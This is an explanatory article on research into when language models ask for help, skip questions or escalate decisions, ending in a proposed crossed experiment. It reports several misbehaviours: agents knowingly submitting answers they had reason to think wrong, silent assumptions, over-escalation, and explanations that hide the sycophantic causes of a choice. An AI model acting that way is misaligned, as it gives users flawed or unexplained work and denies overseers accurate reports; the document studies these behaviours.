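A condescending remark could increase skipping in several ways. It suggests that the last answer was wrong, which may lower the model's confidence in the next one. It also shows that the user disapproves of mistakes, which gives a model that tries to please users a reason to skip. Or it might raise tension, as Makham believed.

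To separate discomfort from low confidence, the experimenter needs remarks that give the same information in different tones. Soligo and colleagues told models their answer was wrong with "No, that's not right. Try again." in some conversations and "WRONG! This is pathetic." in others. After each remark, the experimenter should measure the model's confidence on the next puzzle before mentioning lifelines, then compare skips at equal confidence. The user's preferences also have to stay the same, so the user could say in both versions that a skip and a mistake bother them equally. If the harsher remark still led to more skips, neither lower confidence nor a wish to avoid disapproval would easily explain it.

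Reassurance is hard to use as a comparison because it can do more than soothe the model. Soligo and colleagues roughly halved Gemma's average frustration with reassuring prompts, but one of the prompts described finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible as "both wins". That wording also implies that the user will accept something other than a solution.

The public admission has a different problem. It penalizes mistakes, so a model that gives it any weight has a reason to skip even if it feels no tension. The experimenter could instead require the admission after a low total score, whether from mistakes or skips. Skipping would then no longer protect the model from the admission, so avoiding it would be a weaker explanation for extra skips.

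The wording of the stakes also has to stay the same. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that AI agents could abstain from an action more often when the prompt presented a legal risk as a warning than when it stated the same risk as a fact. The comparison used only seven cases, and the effect wasn't consistent in another setting, but threatening wording could have a similar effect on lifeline use.

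## Do models ask for help when real work requires it?

In the quizzes, a model could always attempt the question alone, and asking for help was often a mistake. Real work can require asking, because an instruction may leave out something that only a person knows. A model that generally avoids uncertainty would probably ask often in such cases, while one that acts as if users want the job finished without interruptions would probably continue without asking.

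### Tasks with missing details

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using software tools. The researchers took 300 tasks that leading models could usually complete, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They removed, blurred or contradicted three to five details in each. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being given a time limit for "quick". Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing a common default, such as three retries.

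The agents could put questions to a simulated person, played by another language model that had the list of gaps. If a question targeted a gap, this model supplied the missing detail. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the web page for the test, the instructions told the agents that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't resolve. The agents still had to find the gaps themselves.

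The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, with recall (*R*), the share of the gaps it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, far below the 44% average of the two. An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything or by asking one good question and guessing the rest.

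In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The database tasks averaged 3.99 gaps and the software tasks 3.55.

| Model | Passed with all details given | Passed when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 1.0 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 38.0% | 23.0% | 28.7% |
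| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 6.6 | 47.0% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 4.5 | 61.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 1.5 | 69.2% | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 1.8 | 60.6% | 30.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 2.7 | 56.6% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 4.7 | 27.7% | 35.8% | 28.2% |

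(The Ask-F1 scores for software are up to four points lower than the formula gives for the precision and recall beside them, perhaps because the researchers averaged the scores task by task.)

An agent has to find every gap to pass, so the drop in passes makes agents look worse at asking than they are. Suppose an agent has a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others. It finds all four in 0.62⁴, or about 15%, of attempts, and has a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude passed 38% of the database tasks. The exact match is partly luck, since the gaps in a task are unlikely to be independent, but a moderate weakness in asking can cause a very large drop in passes.

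The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, but Claude asked more questions than there were gaps on both kinds of task. It asked 4.7 questions per software task but found only about a third of the gaps, mainly because it asked about the wrong things. An agent that was simply reluctant to bother the user wouldn't ask that many questions.

Newer models do much better. In April, the best combined pass rate was 24% and the best combined Ask-F1 was 44%. In Scale Labs' October ranking, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32, both well above April's best on either measure, though it is unclear which one the ranking uses. Some of the gain may come from training on similar tasks, since two-thirds of the tasks are public, but even then language models are not inevitably bad at asking for help.

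### Did Claude know it was stuck?

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and described three patterns. The GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used a column even though the notes listed it as missing from the live database. Gemini asked more questions on database tasks, but many were too broad to get a useful answer. Claude often detected that something was wrong and explored at length without resolving it, using two to five times as much text as the other models.

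The last pattern became the best-known result. In a company blog post, also called *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) wrote that in 45% of its "alignment failures" Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In the paper, the term covers only failures in which an agent pursues the wrong goal, makes something up or knowingly submits bad work. Claude had 20 of these on the database tasks, so the 45% is nine attempts. The researchers also counted 97 attempts with faulty reasoning, so the nine are less than a tenth of Claude's failures on those tasks.

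More importantly, the 45% comes from a version of the test in which Claude had nobody to ask. In the version where it could ask, the figure was 40%, or eight attempts out of 20. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.3-Codex knowingly submitted bad work 12 times in that version and Gemini 11 times. Claude was the only model that the researchers saw state outright that a task was infeasible, but the other models also submitted answers despite evidence that those answers were wrong.

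Those eight attempts are still hard to explain as uncertainty avoidance, because a model that dislikes being wrong should ask rather than submit something it has reason to think is wrong. They fit better with a wish to deliver something. But Claude may already have asked and received "irrelevant question" in reply, as it did for 38% of its questions on database tasks, which would have left it stuck despite trying to get help.

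### Training a model to ask better questions

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B with rewards for its questions. A question that targeted a gap earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps, finding one was worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking a question raised the expected reward if it had more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new gap.

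After training, Ask-F1 was 28 percentage points higher on database tasks and 17 points higher on software tasks, and the model passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved its questions on the other. Precision and recall both rose, so the model hadn't just learned to ask more often.

The researchers conclude that the trained model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. That may be right, but each test used only 30 new tasks, and every one of them contained gaps. The model could have earned much of the same reward by habitually asking specific questions about undefined terms, and the results don't show whether it avoids asking when an instruction is complete. The improvement also doesn't explain why the model asked badly before. Rewarding questions would help a model that hadn't noticed the gaps, as well as one that had noticed them but thought the user didn't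 want questions.

### Help with a picture

The need for help is easier to see when an object is hidden behind a block. In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested 22 multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In seven kinds of task, the model had to identify something it couldn't yet see properly, such as a hidden object, a blurred photograph or a sketch with only one stroke. It could ask the user to move the block, improve the picture or add to the drawing, and would then receive a new image.

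The models were right 79.8% of the time on average when they had a clear view, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to ask for it. Some of this drop occurred because the researchers removed images that models could often identify at first sight. But the models could nearly always have got a better view by asking. On objects hidden behind blocks, average accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. The three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2, almost never asked for the block to be moved and got none of these right.

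The news site The Decoder, in *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, reported that almost none of the models asked for what they needed. This fits the free-form replies, where even LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model, one of the models most likely to ask, made a valid request in only 10.7% of its replies. But some models chose the useful request fairly often when it was one of the listed options.

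De Min and colleagues checked whether those models understood what they were asking for by replacing the useful requests with pointless ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. Three models that had rarely asked did so even less. Three that had asked often kept choosing the requests, and LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna raised its share of requests from 37% to 49%. These three were mostly avoiding the option "I do not know", though a count of requests would have made them look the best at seeking help.

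Hints had a similar effect. When told in the prompt that moving the object might reveal what was behind it, the models made 1.9 more requests per image on average, but accuracy rose only to 25.8%. In 16% of cases, they kept asking until they ran out of turns. They were evidently not very reluctant to ask, but a model can learn from a hint both what is missing and that the user would welcome a request, so either could explain the increase.

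Training changed the models' behaviour more usefully. De Min and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, *r* points for a useful request and nothing for anything else. An answer earns *p* points on average, where *p* is the model's chance of being right, so the best policy is to make a useful request whenever *p* is below *r*. This is the pleaser's rule with *r* in place of *g*. With *r* at 0.75, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 1.2 requests and 38.6% accuracy, better than any of the 22 untrained models. With *r* at 1, it averaged 15.1 requests. On one set of video questions, its accuracy was 55.6% with *r* at 0.75 and 5.4% with *r* at 1. A model can therefore learn to ask far too much because its training rewarded requests too highly, without any dislike of mistakes or any idea of what the user wants.

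### Handing over a decision

In the escalation study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the whole decision to a person, so it didn't have to work out what to ask. The main tasks were predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer.

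If passing it on costs *c*ₗ and a wrong action costs *c*𝓌, acting with a probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*𝓌. The model should pass the decision on when that is more than *c*ₗ, which happens when

*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*𝓌.

If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The same formula can convert a model's estimated threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it. When the prompt gave no costs, GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53%, as if an error cost about twice as much as a person's time. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, which implies a ratio of about 11. The smaller version of Qwen3.5 had a threshold of 56%, and the larger version had one of 81%. Two of the eight models had fitted thresholds above 100%, which no cost ratio can justify.

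Half of the models had thresholds above 90%, so they would escalate too many decisions if an error were four times as bad as an escalation. Asking for help too often therefore isn't limited to quizzes. Six of the models also faced dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and they escalated between 68% and 100% of them, whether or not the prompt gave an accuracy figure.

The models' caution had little to do with their apparent estimates of their own accuracy. To infer these estimates, the researchers measured how often each model escalated when the prompt gave no accuracy figure, then found the stated accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. The self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but a threshold above 100%. GPT-5-mini had the lowest threshold and a self-estimate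 of 80%, close to its real accuracy.

Doubt alone doesn't explain why some models escalate more than others. They must also differ in how they weigh making an error against asking for help, or in what they think the user would prefer. The evidence is indirect, because the models' estimates of their own accuracy come from their escalation choices rather than a separate measure of confidence, and removing the accuracy figure may have changed more than those estimates.

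Training on worked examples made Qwen3.5-9B's choices almost perfect, but only when the prompt gave an accuracy figure, which real work seldom provides. Without that figure, the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time, and between 48% and 68% of the time when the penalty for an error was four times that for escalation. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%.

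### Why quizzes and work give different results

The models in You and colleagues' quiz often consulted an expert when doing so was certain to lower their score, while the agents in HiL-Bench often failed to ask when they couldn't pass without asking. Most of this contrast is between different models, since the quiz used small models with reasoning switched off and HiL-Bench used some of the strongest agents available in early 2026. But Qwen3-32B, which used the quiz expert heavily, also had much room to improve at asking for help in HiL-Bench, so the tasks probably matter too.

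One difference between these tests is when the model is told it can ask for help. The quiz listed asking the expert as a possible reply to every question, and the escalation study offered escalating to a person as one of two choices after every prediction. In HiL-Bench, the instructions mentioned the person at the start, and the agent had to remember this whenever it came to a gap. Naming an option can greatly increase its use, as Moon found with abstention. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents with incomplete instructions, found that the rate of clarifying questions varied substantially with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But naming the option isn't always enough. In ProactiveBench, many models didn't make a useful request even when it was listed as an option.

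The helper also differs between quizzes and real work. A quiz expert answers the same question the model was given, so the model doesn't have to explain anything. The person in HiL-Bench knows only the missing details and responds only to a precise question. *ClarEval* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists "Can you provide more details?" among the typical failures because it doesn't say which details. A model could be just as willing to get help in both settings and still do much worse on real work.

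Training may also have taught models to complete the job. Developers usually collect human ratings on single replies. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) points out that raters therefore rarely see a clarifying question improve the later conversation, and may find a flawed attempt more helpful than a question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposed having raters judge a question by the answer it leads to. Ties would go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

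That tie rule can still favour guessing. Suppose seven out of ten raters want the most obvious reading of a request, and three want something else. A direct answer and a clarifying question both give the seven what they want, so the tie rule picks the direct answer. Only the other three prefer the question. If the majority decides, the model learns to guess, although its guess will be wrong for three users in ten. This is sensible if questions annoy people and mistakes are easy to fix, but much less so when an agent will spend hours building on the guess.

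Models may also ask for help more often in practice than the tests suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including real use of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Claude could be asking more because it is less certain, but complex tasks also involve more decisions to ask about, and a count of questions doesn't show how often Claude failed to notice missing information.

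### Unnoticed gaps or unwanted questions?

A model that doesn't notice missing information has no uncertainty to avoid and no reason to consider whether the user would welcome a question. Much of the evidence fits the explanation that models don't ask because they don't notice the gaps. The GPT models seldom asked and built on false beliefs. Claude found only 11% of the gaps in the database task when it could read the task but not explore the database, compared with 63% when it could do both, so most gaps became visible only during the work. All four models also found fewer than 40% of the gaps in software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming habits that they mistake plausible guesses for knowledge, which would leave them with little uncertainty to prompt a question.

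The type of gap in a request also matters. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that an ambiguous request contains its competing meanings, whereas a request with a missing fact may contain no sign that anything is missing. In AM-Bench, agents scored about 34 percentage points lower when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous. Reluctance to interrupt the user should affect both cases equally. But a missing constraint may also be harder to guess correctly, which would lower the score even if the model detected both kinds of gap equally well.

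Eagerness to deliver is a better explanation when a model notices the gap and carries on anyway. *AgentHabit* (2026) separates agents that state their assumptions from those that treat an assumption as fact. An agent that writes "I assumed that quick means under 20 seconds" has noticed the gap and chosen to finish. It may think the user wants a result, or it may judge, reasonably, that the user would find it easier to correct the number than to answer a question. An agent that says nothing may have missed the gap or hidden it, and the final answer alone can't show which. Silent assumptions were the most common failure in ClarEval's single-reply tests.

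These results also count against the version of eagerness to please that best fitted the quizzes, in which models put extra value on accepting an offer. HiL-Bench's instructions told agents to use the person, so such a model should have asked readily. Eagerness alone could explain both results only if users seemed to want help used in the quizzes and avoided in HiL-Bench, and the prompts don't suggest that. Uncertainty avoidance fits the results more easily, provided that models respond only to uncertainty they have noticed. Even so, some models in ProactiveBench said "I do not know" when they could have asked for a better view, which would have removed the uncertainty.

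In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a newer test in which agents operated a computer for simulated users, the agents did change how often they asked questions depending on what the user said. On tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. Most of the questions to users who wanted to review things were requests for confirmation, so the agents were largely doing as they were told. On tasks that required finding information, where users left out more of what they wanted, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions that all the agents asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

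## How to combine the tests in one experiment

Most published tests vary only some of the factors that might make a model ask for help. An experiment that varies the penalty for asking, what the user wants and the wording of the offer of help, all on the same questions, can compare their effects directly.

### A template from research on people

*The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (Kroczek, May and colleagues, 2024) crossed question difficulty with a social factor. In virtual reality, 46 volunteers sat opposite a man called Moritz, whose replies came from a language model. The prompt made Moritz sociable and talkative for half of them and reserved for the other half. Participants took an eight-minute knowledge test that alternated easy and hard questions, and they could ask Moritz for help.

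Participants asked for help on 90% of the hard questions and 23% of the easy ones. They liked the sociable Moritz much more, rating him 58 out of 100 compared with 41 for the less sociable version. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would ask the sociable Moritz more often, but his personality made no clear difference to how often they asked on hard or easy questions.

Every participant faced both easy and hard questions, so the effect of difficulty doesn't depend on who was in which group. The comparison of agent personalities does, which makes it a much weaker test. On easy questions, the rate of asking for help varied between people with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With 23 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference on those questions only if the difference was at least about 15 points. On hard questions, people asked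 90% of the time, which left little room for an increase. A likeable agent also may not seem any more eager to be asked for help.

The experimenters judged difficulty themselves, and participants rated their confidence only after the test, once for all the answers they gave alone and once for all the answers they gave with help. The study therefore can't show whether people asked for help on the questions they were unsure about. An experiment on a language model can fix these problems, because the same model can respond to every version of every question with no memory of the others.

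### Measuring confidence first

The experimenter could start with 900 four-option questions, plus another 1,000 for calibration. The model first answers each question from a prompt that doesn't mention help, and the experimenter records and calibrates the probability the model gives its chosen answer. If the developer hides the probabilities, the experimenter can ask each question 20 times and count how often the model gives its most common answer. The experimenter can measure difficulty separately by shuffling the options and counting right answers. The 900 questions should cover a wide range of confidence.

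Each trial needs a fresh conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes deference to the user from changes in confidence caused by the model's own earlier replies, and a long quiz would make the two hard to tell apart.

### Eighteen versions of each question

The experimenter then offers an expert who is right 80% of the time and varies three things.

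| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Points deducted for asking | 0, 0.1 or 1.5 |
| The user's remark | "I like it when you ask the expert", "I don't like it when you ask the expert" or "I like to read the results in the evening" |
| Wording of the offer | The expert appears in the list of replies, with or without the line "Remember that the expert is available" |

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions of each question, and 16,200 trials in total. Every version says that a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, that the user's remark doesn't affect the score, and that the model should score as many points as it can.

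The two remarks about the expert are almost identical so that little besides the user's stance changes. *SWAY* (2026) argues that calling a model sycophantic implies it would have responded differently if the user had taken the opposite stance and the content had stayed the same. More realistic descriptions of users often change something else too. *PrefIx* (2026), a classification of what users want from agents, describes a user who wants to confirm every action as prioritising safety, and one who wants no questions as prioritising speed. Mentioning safety could make mistakes seem worse, so a model that asks more often for the first user might be avoiding uncertainty rather than trying to please.

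The experimenter could vary the number of options instead of the wording, for instance by offering either one expert or two identical ones. A model that picked replies at random would ask an expert on a fifth of questions when offered one and on a third when offered two. A model trying to avoid errors or to please the user has no reason to ask more often because a second identical expert is available.

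The digit that stands for asking for help should rotate across questions but stay the same across the 18 versions of each question. That way, a bias toward a particular digit can't be mistaken for an effect of the cost or the user's remark.

In separate conversations, the model should state the score for each outcome and whether the user's remark changes it. You et al. set pass marks of 95% for reading the numbers and 90% for choosing the higher-scoring action, and required the lower end of the confidence interval to reach them. None of their seven models reached the 90% mark when given only the accuracy and cost. A model that fails should get a chance to reason before it replies. If it still fails, its reaction to the cost is little evidence of its motives, though its reaction to the user's remark may still be informative.

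### Fixing the predictions

Before the main run, the experimenter should write down what each explanation predicts and how large an effect must be to matter. Moon did this and made a digital fingerprint of the plan so that later changes could be detected. Moon would count a rise in abstention of at least 10 percentage points as a clear yes, and a rise whose upper confidence limit was below 3 points as a clear no. In the test that supplied the probability of being right, the models' slight response to the threshold was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it was a clear no by that test's cut-offs. Moon's record is largely self-attested, so a public registry like the one Kroczek and colleagues used would be better.

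If models seek help to avoid uncertainty, the user's remark should make no difference, but a non-significant result doesn't confirm this. You et al. counted a response as "little change" only if its whole 95% interval lay within 5 points of zero. The same margin would suit this experiment.

### How many questions

Three skips in 20 give a rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 36%. The original lifeline quiz, with its 20 puzzles, therefore couldn't distinguish a model that usually skips one puzzle from a model that usually skips seven. Repeating it helps less than it seems to. If half the variation in skipping comes from differences between puzzles, 40 runs of the same 20 puzzles are worth only

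800/(1 + 39 × 0.5) ≈ 39

independent decisions. If the model always gives its most probable reply, repeating an identical prompt adds almost nothing.

An experimenter needs about 1,570 trials in each of two independent groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% rate of asking for help from a 55% rate. Showing that two rates are nearly the same is harder. If both true rates were 50%, groups of that size would have only a 60% chance of producing a confidence interval for the difference that stayed within 5 points of zero.

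Using the same questions in every condition reduces the number needed, because only questions on which the model's decision changes affect the comparison. If a remark makes the model start asking on 7.5% of questions and stop asking on 2.5%, detecting the net rise of 5 percentage points takes about 310 questions. If the figures are 15% and 10%, it takes about 780. A set of 900 is therefore reasonable for the main comparisons.

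Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, for example if the user's remark matters more when help is free. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about four times as many trials in total as detecting a simple difference of 5 points. With 900 questions, the experimenter can expect to detect only interactions of about 10 points or more.

### The regression

Logistic regression works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 75% chance is odds of 3. The regression adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds:

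log-odds of asking = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (log-odds of confidence) + *β*₂ × (small charge) + *β*₃ × (certain loss) + *β*₄ × (user welcomes asking) + *β*₅ × (user dislikes asking) + *β*₆ × (reminder) + interactions

Each term after confidence is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Difficulty can go in as a further term.

| Coefficient | What it tells the experimenter |
|---|---|
| *β*₁ | Negative if the model asks more when in doubt, which is sensible when help is free and fits almost every explanation |
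| *β*₂ and *β*₃ | How far each charge reduces asking; values near zero mean that the model barely reacts to the charge, for whatever reason |
| *β*₄ and *β*₅ | Positive and negative respectively if the model asks in order to please |
| *β*₆ | How much asking the reminder produces |
| Confidence × certain loss | Whether doubt matters as much when asking can't pay; if it does, and the model understands the rules, this favours uncertainty avoidance |
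| User's wish × certain loss | Whether the model gives up points to please |
| User's wish × confidence | Whether the user's wish matters more when the model is unsure |

With interactions in the regression, *β*₄ is the effect of a welcoming remark when help is free, confidence is 50% and there is no reminder, not the average effect over the whole experiment.

The 18 decisions about one question aren't independent, so the experimenter should calculate confidence intervals by resampling questions and keeping each question's decisions together, as You and colleagues did. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that their standard errors may be slightly too small in the phase where they repeated the same questions at different thresholds.

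### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A model has 25% confidence on 300 questions, 50% on another 300 and 75% on the rest. The table shows how often it asks for help when each request deducts 1.5 points, which guarantees a loss.

| Confidence | User dislikes asking | No stated wish | User welcomes asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
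| 75% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

Each step down in confidence divides the odds of being right by three and multiplies the odds of asking by three, so the coefficient for confidence is −1. This is realistic, since You and colleagues' seven models had coefficients between −1.37 and −0.52. The welcoming remark doubles the odds of asking (a coefficient of 0.69), and the unwelcoming one halves them (−0.69). If making help free triples the odds of asking in every cell, *β*₃ is −1.10 and those terms don't interact.

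The model asks least often (14.3%) when it is 75% confident and the user dislikes asking. It asks most often (85.7%) when it is 25% confident and the user welcomes asking. Lowering confidence accounts for 45.7 points (64%) of the 71.4-point gap, and changing the user's wish accounts for the other 25.7 points (36%). In this table, the split is the same whichever changes first. When the order matters, the experimenter can average the results of both orders.

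These shares depend on the choice of questions. If the model were about 50% confident on all of them, confidence would explain almost nothing, even though the model would be just as sensitive to it. The coefficients are therefore better than the shares for comparing experiments.

Neither explanation alone accounts for this model's behavior. When the user states no wish, the model still asks for help on half the questions, mostly the ones it is unsure about, even though asking guarantees a loss. If the model understands the rules, this fits uncertainty avoidance. But the user's remark changes the average rate of asking from 35.9% to 64.1%, which only eagerness to please predicts. Eagerness to please could also explain some of the asking when the user states no wish, if the model assumes that users hate mistakes. To test this, the experimenter should add a user who says that wrong answers don't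 bother them.

The user's wish has the same effect on the odds at all three confidence levels. It makes a difference of 33.3 percentage points at 50% confidence and 25.7 at the other two levels, because the same change in odds produces a smaller change in a percentage near 0 or 100. The larger difference at 50% is therefore not an interaction on the odds scale.

### Errors that would reverse the reading

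The user's remark might change the model's confidence. Suppose "I like it when you ask the expert" lowers it from 75% to 60%. The model's odds of being right halve, and with a coefficient of −1 its odds of asking double. Asking rises from 25% to 40%, exactly as in the table, without any wish to please. To check for this, the experimenter should measure confidence again with each remark in the prompt but no option to ask. If the remark's effect disappears when this second measurement is added to the regression, self-doubt is a better explanation than a wish to please.

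If the model misreads the charge for asking, sensible behaviour could look like uncertainty avoidance. A model that thinks the 1.5-point charge applies only when the expert is wrong could ask much more often when it is less confident, even though asking guarantees a loss, because it is maximising its score under the wrong rules. Listing the score for each of the four possible outcomes makes this misreading less likely. The prompt should also say that the quiz, not the user, sets the charge, because a model could take a user's charge as a sign that the user doesn't want it to ask.

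### The model's own explanation

The model in the invented example might say that it asked every time because it was unsure, and an experimenter who believed it would miss the effect of the user's wish. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after giving its answer. That computation may not draw on whatever caused the decision, and a cause the explanation leaves out may still have affected the decision.

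Attempts to please may be especially easy to miss. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models followed hints meant to invite sycophancy 45.5% of the time, more than any other type of hint, but acknowledged them only 43.6% of the time. Statements of doubt are also unreliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes how reframing can change statements such as "I'm uncertain" even when the state they are supposed to describe stays the same.

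A model that explains its reasoning thoughtfully may still have poor judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models make judgements, then told them the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but it had been the least accurate and most confident model in the blind version of the task.

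*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. But about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two very small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. Explanations are useful for deciding what to test next.

The crossed experiment can also test the model's explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one factor in a prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions that factor. The experimenter could take the questions on which the model asks for help only when the user welcomes it, and count how many explanations mention the user's remark. The experimenter should request the explanation after the model decides, because the request may influence the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026)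 warns.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used a more direct test. Models chose between short profiles and said what a rejected one lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added to the rejected profile either a sentence supplying that kind of fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, the relevant sentence made them switch to the rejected profile more often than the irrelevant one did, but a second group of three showed no clear effect. In a version with more profiles, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had criticised than when added to one it hadn't mentioned.

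The same method would work for help-seeking. If a model says it asked for help because it couldn't remember when a treaty was signed, the experimenter can repeat the question with the date supplied, and again with an unrelated date. If the model stops asking for help only when given the treaty's date, its stated reason probably influenced its decision.
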